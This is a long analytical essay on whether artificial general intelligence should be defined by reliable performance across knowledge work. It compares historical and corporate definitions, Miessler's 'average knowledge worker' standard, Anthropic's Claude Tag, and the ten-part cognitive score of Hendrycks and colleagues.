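# Does artificial general intelligence require reliable performance across all knowledge work?

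## What it means to say that AGI requires all knowledge work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives roughly that as the common definition but warns that others differ. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else unless people reprogrammed it, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. An AGI would carry its ability from one field into another. Several AI companies say they aim to build AGI, but they disagree on what it is.

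Knowledge work is paid work that mainly involves handling information and could be done from a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, legal research, market analysis, and much of management. Besides producing documents, an employee in such a job attends meetings, reports to a manager, notices when a figure is missing and finds out who has it, and works out how to act on a vague request. Over time, colleagues learn whether they can rely on that employee.

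The claim that AGI requires all knowledge work means that no system counts as AGI until it can reliably do all the work of every knowledge job. Few people have written down a definition quite this strict. Daniel Miessler's is fairly close, since it counts a system as AGI once it can replace an average knowledge worker. Definitions based on mental ability or speed of learning do not mention jobs. Still, people have linked AGI to work for about as long as the term has existed.

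### From arms races to job lists

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about war, contains one of the earliest definitions of AGI. Gubrud thought self-replicating nanotechnology and advanced AI would make armed peace unstable. People had always limited the pace of arms production, because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

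Under Gubrud's definition, the system rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The third part, which concerns the system's use rather than the machine itself, matters most to his argument. Gubrud said outright that such a system need not be conscious or have any other competence its application does not require. He cared that it could stand in for a human brain at running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

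(The term's origin is itself in some dispute. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates it to the mid-20th century without citing a text, and Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)* credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining and popularizing it in 2002. Gubrud's paper has the phrase and a definition five years before that.)

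Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would pass if they could perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Researchers could measure progress toward passing by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably.

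Nilsson's lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) again present the employment test alongside Turing's, and show 22 job titles from an American list of more than 1,500. The titles include paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. A person could do perhaps eight of the 22 entirely from a computer. Nilsson's test therefore covers much besides knowledge work, and a system that could do every office job but no other kind would fail most of his sample.

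*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nilsson required only that someone be able to automate the jobs, not that employers actually do so. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Adoption depends on wages, laws and habits, so a test that required adoption would measure those as well as what the machine can do.

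He also expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He added that humans do all of those things. Humans do them collectively, but no one person is a geographer, a small-engine repairer and a marriage counsellor. MIRI makes the same complaint about giving a machine vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but partly withdraws it because an unusually able person with a lifetime to train for each job might pass nearly all of them, and an AGI could presumably train much faster.

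In his own abstract, which Adams and colleagues took as the "pragmatic goal" of their research roadmap, Nilsson likewise argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than many special-purpose ones. On that reading, the machine must be able to learn any job but need not know them all from the start.

### The Charter, phrase by phrase

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition are open to interpretation.

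"Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition concerns supervision. A system that writes excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to direct each clause would seem to fail, though OpenAI doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be. The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system must do all the work or a large collection of specialists would be enough, though Nilsson would have rejected the collection.

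OpenAI's definition uses the word "outperform", so a machine that only matches humans does not literally meet it, unless lower cost or higher speed counts as better performance. OpenAI does not say whether they do. "Humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average one. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same ambiguity in Microsoft's and Google's definitions.

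Then "most". This is the word that separates the Charter from the claim that AGI requires *all* knowledge work. A system could be useless at two-fifths of valuable work and still be AGI by OpenAI's definition. (Two-fifths of what? Of job titles, of hours worked or of wages paid? The answers could differ a good deal.)

Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes work done by hand, such as nursing and plumbing. The Charter is therefore broader than the all-knowledge-work claim in the kinds of work it covers, but laxer in requiring only most of that work. A system that did all knowledge work and nothing else would qualify only if knowledge work made up more than half of what is economically valuable. In practice, many people now read the phrase as covering only computer work. Science News describes the definition of AGI narrowing in two steps, first from any human task, including fixing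 a car, to any task a person could do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. The first step happened because progress in robotics was slow.

OpenAI has not described AGI in the same way each time. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentions work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is for AGI to benefit everyone but does not define AGI. He does use the word "reliably", but to say that users should reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with OpenAI's products.

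### Four things a definition has to fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that most definitions of AGI look like descriptions but are stipulations with hidden parameters. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. For definitions that refer to work, the four most important parameters to state are which work is included, whom the system is compared with, how often it must succeed, and how much supervision it receives.

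METR's working definition is a useful fourth case beside the three historical ones because METR plainly tried to make it stricter. METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months.

| Definition | Which work | Compared with whom | How often it must succeed | How much supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
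| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | The human brain | Not stated | Not stated, though the machine replaces the person |
| Nilsson, 2005 | The jobs people hold, manual ones included | Whoever ordinarily does the job | "Acceptably" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated | "Highly autonomous" |
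| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Not stated | Implied by "automates" |

No entry in the fourth column gives a success rate. The comparison with people implies one only if performance means accuracy. By that measure, if bookkeepers close the month's accounts correctly 97 times in 100, a system that does so 80 times in 100 does not outperform them. But a buyer might still call the system better if it costs a hundredth as much and someone can check its accounts in ten minutes.

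That example also shows why nobody can settle the third choice without settling the fourth. Suppose a system produces a correct report seven times in ten, and a manager catches every faulty one and has it redone. The firm ends up with only correct reports, but it needs a manager to read all of them. A success rate means little without knowing who checked the work and how much of it the checker did.

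### What the wording is worth in years

Expert forecasts can differ by decades depending on these choices. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would reach two milestones, and Aguilera Briones reports the medians. The first milestone was that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The second was the full automation of labour, which the survey asked about in terms of occupations, and its chance did not reach 50% until 2116.

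The two median answers are 69 years apart, and it is hard to see how both can be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may simply answer differently when they picture a list of tasks than when they picture a surgeon or a head teacher. Or they may think a job contains something that no list of its tasks captures. Sun takes that view, writing that most jobs also require agency, relational skills and adapting to change. The medians don't show which explanation is correct. If the second is, testing AI systems on separate tasks leaves out part of the job.

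A survey could use a still stricter definition of AGI, such as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. This would set a high bar for the first two choices, since it would include every such occupation and compare the system with someone whom few colleagues surpass. It would not specify how often the system must succeed or who checks its work.

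The date from such a survey might also be conditional. Suppose a forecaster gives 2060 as the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and puts the chance that it does at 70%. The forecaster then gives AGI a 35% chance (half of 70%) of arriving by 2060, so a headline with only the year would make the forecast sound much more confident than it was.

### Generality is not intelligence

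Work-based definitions of AGI tend to conflate generality and intelligence. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Intelligence is how well it reasons, solves hard problems or learns new skills. Reliability is separate from both, and is how consistently the system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of work.

Two imaginary systems attempt a hundred kinds of knowledge work. System A succeeds 99% of the time at 40 of them and never at the other 60. System B succeeds 70% of the time at each of the hundred. Which is closer to AGI?

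B looks more general because it succeeds at 70% of jobs drawn at random from the hundred kinds, while A succeeds at 39.6% (0.4 × 0.99). But the number of kinds of work B can do depends on the success rate required. If a system must succeed more than half the time, B can do all hundred kinds and A can do 40. If it must succeed 95% of the time, A can still do 40, but B can do none. Counting the kinds of work a system can do therefore involves a decision about reliability, even if the person counting doesn't notice it.

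An employer would probably take yet another view. Suppose all its work falls within A's 40 kinds and comes in batches of five jobs, with independent failures. A would complete a whole batch about 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and B about 17% of the time. Most firms would sensibly buy A and hire people for everything else, but that choice wouldn't show which system is more general.

We can't tell from these figures which system is more intelligent. A's makers may have given it thousands of worked examples for each of its 40 kinds of work, and it may be unable to learn another. Or A may learn faster than any person and fail at the other 60 because it has no access to email. B might be a mediocre reasoner that knows a lot, or a brilliant one that is careless. To compare their intelligence, we would need to know how hard the problems were and how much preparation each system needed.

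MIRI describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs available and is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. A typical person has a rather similar profile, but the Kludge AI would lack the capacity to deal with a somewhat arbitrary new problem and to transfer what it learned in one field to another. Adding a program for every job on Nilsson's list would widen its range without giving it that capacity. At least in principle, developers could extend its range to every task this way, one program at a time.

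### Three senses of "requires"

People who argue about whether AGI requires reliable performance across all knowledge work often mean different things by "requires", and evidence that bears on one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

"Requires" can express a claim about what "AGI" means. On this reading, doing knowledge work is part of being AGI, just as having three sides is part of being a triangle. A system that fails at the work is then not AGI, even if it is brilliant at proving theorems, and no further discovery about its reasoning could change that. OpenAI's Charter reads like a definition of this kind. Anyone who accepts such a definition still has to make the four choices.

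The requirement can be about *evidence*. On this view, AGI is some underlying ability, and performance at work is evidence of it, as a fever is good evidence of an infection. Failure counts against the system unless the failure has an unrelated cause, such as a missing password for the accounts software. Success counts in the system's favor unless someone has found a shortcut that does the work without the ability. Shortcuts have misled AI researchers before. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Programs later surpassed the best human players but could still only play chess. MIRI also cites Google's driverless car. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken driving through real traffic as proof of general intelligence, and would not have guessed that Google would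 first map almost every road in the country with high precision.

The claim can instead concern what *employers* require. A firm may want 99% accuracy, an audit trail and someone who is legally liable before it uses any system for payroll. Those are conditions for using a system, not for counting it as AGI. A firm could turn down a real AGI because it was too expensive or because an insurer objected, and firms buy software that nobody considers AGI. Fletcher and Khan mention Excel, which beats people at financial calculation, and Google's search engine, which for at least a decade has recalled more than any single human could.

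Nilsson moved between the first two senses. He wrote that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks. If so, a system that fails his employment test is not human-level, but one that passes could still fall short. He evidently saw this, since he went on to argue against reaching the goal with special-purpose machines.

### Is economic value the wrong thing to measure?

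The main objection to definitions like OpenAI's is that economic value depends on what other people want, what they can pay and what the law permits, so it is not a property of a mind. If demand for translation collapsed, human and machine translators would be no less intelligent, but the set of "economically valuable work" would change. A system near the threshold could then gain or lose AGI status without any change to the system itself.

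If AGI is defined by the current economic value of work, the definition could keep getting harder to meet as AI improves. A machine that does a kind of work at almost no cost will tend to push down the price of that work. As AI gets better at something, less of the economy's value lies there and more lies in whatever AI still does badly. Fixing the list of jobs at some date, say 2018, would solve this, but the definition would then refer to an old labour market and could include obsolete work, such as making buggy whips, Nilsson's example.

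Researchers who define intelligence for scientific purposes mostly leave out economic value. According to Fletcher and Khan's review, this literature emphasizes adaptation, learning, transfer and acting under constraints more than automating a narrow band of valuable tasks. Fletcher and Khan also regard the companies' own definitions as political instruments that direct attention to certain abilities and make existing business models look legitimate. In the extreme case, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents. A large advertising business could meet that threshold without any general intelligence.

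The argument for using work as the test is practical, since nobody can observe general intelligence directly, but almost anyone can tell whether the accounts are right. Work is also what most people outside the field care about, because their wages depend on it. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* focuses on whether AI can "hold down a job" and treats the older question of whether it can think as now secondary. MIRI's author leaned towards Nilsson's test for similarly practical reasons, as something that "will do for now".

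I think there is also a better reason than convenience to define AGI by knowledge work, which is that jobs require kinds of judgement that an examiner would not think to test. Most tests of AI systems set well-specified problems with known answers. Fletcher and Khan observe that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and the norms are ambiguous, and these conditions are common in an ordinary week of office work. Science News quotes David Rein of METR making a similar point, that we can learn little about what models can do in the real world from the benchmark results that AI companies publish.

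Work is measurable and important, which is a good reason to use it as evidence of AGI but a weaker reason to make it part of the definition. Body temperature is also measurable and important, but it does not define health. OpenAI stipulates that AGI is whatever outperforms people at most valuable work. This is not a factual mistake, but anyone who adopts the definition has to accept its consequences, including that a change in prices alone could determine whether a system counts as AGI.

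## Miessler's definition: a system that can replace an average knowledge worker

Daniel Miessler, an engineer who has published technical essays on his website since 1999, defines AGI by a single job rather than by most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter does. In *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028* (2023), he counts a system as AGI if it could replace a knowledge worker earning the average US salary for knowledge work, which he puts at $87,342 based on a Payscale study of 302 salary profiles. Later versions drop the salary and refer only to an average knowledge worker.

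The salary makes the definition look more exact than it is, because we can infer very little about what workers do from what they earn. A junior lawyer in one city and a senior bookkeeper in another might both earn $87,342, but a system that could replace one might be useless as a replacement for the other.

In the same post he gave AGI a 60% chance in 2025 and 90% in 2028. These must be cumulative probabilities, since they add up to more than 100%. They therefore imply that if AGI didn't arrive in 2025, it had a 75% chance of arriving in the next three years (30 of the remaining 40 points). In March 2026 he was still waiting for a product that met his definition, so by his own account AGI did not arrive in 2025. An event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time, so one miss tells us little about his judgement.

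### Altman's co-worker

Miessler was trying to improve on a definition from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. New York magazine's profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quotes Altman as equating AGI with a "median human" whom a company could hire as a co-worker. The profile cites the phrase as an example of his tone-deafness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* reports that critics took him to mean AGI would effortlessly replace people of average skill.

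Miessler also complains that Altman seems to be talking about knowledge work but doesn't say so, since he plainly isn't picturing an average construction worker. Miessler's own definition is better on that point because it specifies knowledge workers. He objects to "median" as well, because mean and median are different kinds of average. This objection is harder to follow, since "median" specifies one kind, while "average" in his own definition could mean either. The two differ for salaries because a few very high earners pull up the mean.

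In another post, *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler doubts that a median IQ of 100 is enough for a solid programmer, attorney or scientist, and suggests about 120. But he writes that the important thing about the co-worker Altman describes is that you can hire it to learn anything, whether that is paperwork, giving lectures or designing a system. Nilsson likewise wanted a machine that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Miessler's own definition leaves out this ability to learn new jobs, and a system could replace someone in one job without being able to learn a second.

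(Altman has since cooled on the term. In January 2025 he said it had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and that you could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five levels of progress AGI.)

### What one office job contains

Miessler lists the system's duties in *Functional vs. Technical AGI* (2025). The system goes to employee onboarding, meets its coworkers and joins Zoom calls. It takes direction from management, works with peers, writes code and tests other programmers' code. It takes feedback, changes direction when someone adjusts the scope of a project, sends updates to its managers and writes reports. The coding is specific to programming jobs, but nearly every office job includes the other duties.

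Miessler argues in *I Think AGI Just Happened* (2026) that doing all this counts as general intelligence because of the "chaos of knowledge work". Even the most basic role, he says, contains dozens or hundreds of random small tasks in a day or a week. In one morning, an office coordinator might chase a signature, reconcile two versions of a budget and work out why a supplier has stopped replying. Nobody wrote these tasks as a test, so a developer can't easily prepare a system for exactly these tasks. A system that copes with them week after week must be able to do a fairly wide range of tasks.

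But this is the range of a single job. The coordinator's tasks differ, but they involve the same colleagues and software and many of the same documents. Miessler accepts this limit. His example from 2023 is a customer service system with an agent at the top, others running sub-departments, and teams of agents below them that specialise by region and language. The system doesn't need to do accounting, because a firm can get a separate AGI for that. He points out that firms hire people the same way, and that nobody would make a career accountant head of customer service at Bank of America.

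The comparison with hiring is limited, because the accountant could retrain and might run a customer service team in five years, while the definition doesn't require the customer service system ever to learn accounting. So although Miessler's definition sounds close to the claim that AGI requires all knowledge work, it requires much less, since a system only has to do one average job.

### Faking generality

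Miessler acknowledges that a system could meet his definition without being generally intelligent. In the February 2025 post, he separates "functional AGI", which can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, from "technical AGI", which can apply what it knows to challenges it has never seen. A functional AGI might be an elaborate arrangement of 319 models that only appears to generalise. That doesn't matter to him, because someone has lost a good job in either case.

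A year later, *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AGI. "Soft AGI" is a product that emulates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers. "Hard AGI" actually learns as generally as a human, and can therefore do most cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Miessler considers AGI to be the soft kind because he cares more about humans than about computer science, and he notes that companies worldwide pay knowledge workers $50 trillion a year.

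This is hard to reconcile with the argument from chaos. If coping with an ordinary job takes real generality, 319 narrow models shouldn't be able to do it, and if they can, doing the job is weaker evidence of generality than Miessler suggests. He could reply that the models only have to cover the tasks that come up, and that a large enough collection would do so for most jobs. That may be true over a month, but over several years a job tends to produce something that nobody planned for, such as a merger or a new regulation. A system that only emulates learning would then need its developers to extend it. The length of the observation period therefore matters a good deal, but Miessler doesn't specify one.

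He also assumes that a technical AGI would "naturally" achieve functional AGI. This seems hasty, because a system could learn new subjects faster than any person and still be a poor employee if it had no access to the firm's files or made a careless mistake in one report out of six.

### Karpathy's ten years

Miessler disagrees with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, mostly because they are talking about the two different kinds of AGI. After Karpathy appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, many people understood him to be saying that AGI was ten years away. Miessler replied within days in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* (2025), predicting AGI before 2028. Karpathy was using a definition from his time at OpenAI, which Miessler calls a good "pure" or computer science definition but the wrong one to focus on now. The objections Miessler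 attributes to Karpathy are about the models themselves, including the limits of using reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) to build a model that keeps learning.

Miessler grants all of this but writes that Karpathy is "focused on the wrong thing". He argues that companies that want to replace project managers will build software to work around the limits of current models rather than wait for a better one. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he loosely estimates was five times better at launch than the bare models at helping developers write code.

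His other reason is that the bar is low and stays where it is. AI systems improve every few months, and in his view the bottom half of knowledge workers has not improved at all since ChatGPT appeared. This changes the definition without announcing it. Being good enough to replace a bad worker is an easier standard than being good enough to replace an average one. (Replacing the *whole* bottom half is not so easy, since the best people in it are about as good as the median worker.)

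Miessler and Karpathy could both be right about the dates if they mean different things by AGI. They could still disagree about how well the software around a model can make up for the model's inability to keep learning, which is a factual question. An employee in her sixth month knows which director hates surprises and which spreadsheet is unreliable. If a job depends heavily on that kind of knowledge, Karpathy's objection counts against functional AGI too.

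### Claude Tag

In March 2026 Miessler predicted that at least one commercial product would replace knowledge workers in 2026 or 2027. Such a product would go through orientation like a new employee, take instruction from a manager, interact with the team and deliver results. In June Anthropic released Claude Tag, which Fortune (2026) described as operating like a virtual employee.

Claude Tag works inside Slack, the workplace messaging service. An administrator chooses which channels it can join and which tools and data it can use in each. Anyone in the channel can type "@Claude" and a request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it breaks the task into stages, works through them with the tools it has, and posts the result in the thread. Everyone in a channel shares the same Claude, so one person can pick up where another left off. It remembers relevant information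 from its channels, can schedule tasks for itself, and can pursue a project for hours or days. If the firm turns on "ambient" behaviour, it also follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet.

Two weeks after the launch, Miessler wrote that he was 85% sure this was AGI by his definition. He thought companies had lacked only a way to hand over the work without first having experts collect the context and write the instructions. He had read the product's documentation and watched an Anthropic webinar, but he did not report testing the product.

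Miessler makes the case through an imaginary employee called Chris, an administrator and coordinator who has been with his company for 13 years. Chris organises meetings and writes plans and summaries, but he isn't good at reports and needs help with anything technical. A new manager asks Claude Tag to read every email, document, Slack message and meeting transcript from Chris's time there, work out what he did and how well, and schedule tasks that do it better. After 37 minutes, Claude Tag replies that Chris was writing three reports and 48 emails a week and coordinating 18 meetings. It has scheduled all of that, along with 37 things he never got good at. Miessler writes that "some manager just replaced an employee" with one prompt.

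Chris and the numbers are fictional, so the story can't show that the product would succeed, but it does show what would have to go right. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Tag*, the product starts with no access of its own to a company's outside systems, so someone would have to connect the email archive, the calendar and the document store before the manager typed anything. Few firms have transcripts of meetings from 13 years ago. The records would also leave out whatever Chris did by walking over to someone's desk, which could be a large part of a coordinator's job.

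The work would also run through several systems at once. Sacra's *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex* reports one user's experience with a related Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex. Workflows with up to three tools had become dependable enough to use, and they flagged quality problems with above 85% accuracy. Chains of four or five tools still broke in ways that took days to debug, because one error spread to later steps before any agent caught it. Although this is only one person's account of different products, Chris's job looks more like the long chains.

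Karpathy was impressed by Claude Tag too. *What is Claude Tag?*, by eesel AI, quotes him calling it the "3rd major redesign of LLM UIUX", meaning the way people interact with language models. Miessler adds that Karpathy defended it against people who dismissed it as a mediocre Slack bot, arguing that the hard part is getting an agent to work across a whole organisation. But he was praising an interface, and someone can do that while still expecting AGI to take ten years.

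### Claude Tag at work

Most of the detailed accounts of Claude Tag in use come from Anthropic's staff or from customers Anthropic quotes. Anthropic chose these examples and sells the product, and none of them is a controlled trial. They are still more informative than the story about Chris because they include some of what went wrong.

Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes a marketer, Hema Thanki, who faced a thread of more than 15 messages in which colleagues disagreed about what a sales rep needed. Without first resolving the disagreement, she asked Claude Tag to read the thread and write the one-page document the rep wanted. It produced a two-page draft in about two minutes. Thanki then asked whether everything in it was correct, supplied two official sources, and noticed that Claude Tag had worked from a truncated copy of the thread, which had skewed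 the framing, so she pasted in the rest. The fourth version went to the product lead for review 45 minutes after the first request.

Claude Tag made something useful of a vague request, but it was Thanki who noticed the missing context. In another of Todorova's cases, Steph Soderborg asked for every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. After 50 minutes she had a list of 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones. When she asked Claude Tag to check its work, it found 15 more. If all 15 were genuine and new, the first list contained 37 of at least 52 issues, or about 71%. Soderborg estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week full-time, if she had ever got to it. Many managers would gladly take 71% in under an hour, but they would be less happy if nobody had thought to ask for the second pass.

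In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company's internal version of Claude Tag now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests (proposed changes to code). Wu still considers Claude Code the better tool for the most complex tasks. A named owner reviews every change to critical parts of the code by hand. An automated reviewer now checks changes to the outer layers without human review, but Anthropic took more than six months to make that switch. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem.

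Set against Miessler's 2025 list, these accounts cover many of the duties, some of them only partly.

| Duty on Miessler's list | Nearest thing in Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|
| Onboarding, meeting coworkers | An administrator connects tools and channels, and Claude Tag builds up a memory of each channel |
| Joining calls | Not among the uses in the documentation |
| Taking direction, working with peers | Anyone in a channel can give it a task, and several people can steer the same task |
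| Writing code | It opens pull requests, and people still review the critical ones |
| Taking feedback | A lawyer told it to verify its own queries, and it added this to its standing instructions |
| Changing direction | It rewrote Thanki's document after she supplied the missing context |
| Updates and reports | It posts progress checklists and scheduled digests |

Human checks should count against the product only where they exceed the checking Chris needed, and Anthropic's accounts contain no figure for that. Firms review their employees' work too, and a product lead would presumably have read Thanki's document even if she had written every word of it. Miessler wrote in 2023 that people would still give the system goals, get reports from it and check its progress, as they would with an employee. In the webinar that convinced him, Anthropic's advice was to "let it own the process, verify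 the result". If verifying takes a manager an hour a day, the manager's time has replaced some of Chris's.

### Replacing a worker and doing the job

Even if a firm let Chris go and gave his work to Claude Tag, we couldn't conclude that Claude Tag did his whole job. Suppose Chris spends 28 of his 40 hours a week on reports, emails and scheduling, eight answering colleagues who don't know whom to ask, and four on a newsletter that nobody reads. The firm could replace him completely by automating the first 28 hours, which are 70% of his work, giving the eight hours of questions to two colleagues, and dropping the newsletter.

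A firm can use a system to cut jobs in a department even if the system can't do any one of those jobs. If ten coordinators each spend 30% of their time on work that software can take over, the firm can divide the remaining work among seven of them and let the other three go. Tools much simpler than Claude Tag could have the same effect, and nobody would call them AGI.

Miessler makes this problem worse when he explains why average workers are easy to replace. He says many of them have what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs" and do the minimum they can get away with. If a job is pointless, the firm can replace the worker with nothing, so a system that does nothing would meet his definition.

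Conversely, a system might do everything Chris did, including the conversations at people's desks, and the firm might still keep him because clients want to deal with a person or because the system costs too much. Miessler guesses that for many jobs AI will cost between 1% and 50% of a worker's pay, but that is a guess about price, not ability. His definition, like Nilsson's employment test, allows for a capable system that firms choose not to use, because it requires only that the system *can* replace a worker. In his reply to Karpathy, though, Miessler proposed a different benchmark: "Are companies actually replacing workers with this system? Yes or no?" By that benchmark, whether AGI exists could depend on clients' preferences.

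The benchmark makes good sense as a guide to who may lose their job, which Miessler says plainly is what he cares about. To test whether a system can do the work, a company would have to give it the same job as the person. The system would get all of Chris's tasks, including the surprises and the ones nobody wrote down, with the access he had and no more of his manager's time than he took. After some months, the company would compare the two. Miessler expects companies to make roughly this kind of comparison once they have both sets of work side by side, and researchers have begun to measure how agents perform among simulated colleagues. If Claude Tag did as well as Chris, it would have shown that it can do one coordinator's job in one company. It would then be AGI under Miessler's 2023 definition, even if the company had to buy a different system to do its accounts.

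## Definitions by mental ability: the ten-part cognitive score and ARC-AGI

Miessler would count a system as AGI for doing one coordinator's job, even if it could never learn another. Two well-known definitions of AGI instead measure general ability and mention no jobs, much as psychologists test what a person can do in general and leave employers to decide which jobs would suit that person. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors score a system on ten mental abilities, while François Chollet asks how efficiently it learns something new.

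### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, who has for years criticised claims made for AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of mental tests and used a statistical method, factor analysis, to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten components, each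 worth 10% of the total score.

| Component | An example of what it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
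| Working memory | Adding to a list of numbers, then reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the way out of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
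| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Companies sometimes train on questions very like those in a test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or use similar ones. This makes the score harder to inflate than one from a fixed benchmark, but two graders could reach different totals, which the researchers accept.

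The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastering everything in the table, and most graduates would lose points somewhere, perhaps on calculus or on telling which of two notes is higher. The weights are debatable too. Planning counts for one point in a hundred, the same as musical judgement, and working out what another person knows or believes counts for two. Someone hiring a coordinator would give both abilities more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten components equally to favour breadth, and they say other schemes could be reasonable.

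GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's, mostly because of higher scores in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores for only those two models. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so we shouldn't treat its 57% as the score of the best current systems.

### GPT-5's missing memory

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience. Several of their sample questions could come from an office. One asks the system to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week, and another asks what topic came up in yesterday's conversation with a colleague. The system should also keep applying a correction without further reminders. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a lack of long-term memory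 storage to amnesia, because the system must relearn the context every time.

Developers can work around the problem by giving the model a very long record of past work each time, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use something the system does well to cover for something it can't do. They regard the long records as expensive and inefficient, and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

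But their definition consists of tasks, which don't specify how a system should do them. Claude Tag keeps a memory of each channel, and it saved a lawyer's correction among its standing instructions. If it still follows that correction next month, it has done what the test requires, even though the underlying model has learned nothing. People also write things down, but notes would fall short when a job depends on a detail nobody thought worth recording, such as a supplier's odd tone on the phone three weeks before it stopped delivering. An employee might remember that, but a system that only has its notes would not. A good test of memory should therefore include details whose importance becomes clear later.

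### Ninety per cent, and unable to learn the job

A system that is perfect at nine of the ten equally weighted components but has no long-term memory storage would score 90%. If a company hired it as a coordinator and explained on Monday how the director likes her reports, the company would have to explain again on Tuesday. The system could not learn a job from one day to the next, though it could be very useful for work that someone can explain in full each morning.

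Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, saying that a system with that profile would be "functionally impaired". They recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits rather badly with taking an average, because a high score in mathematics can then make up for amnesia.

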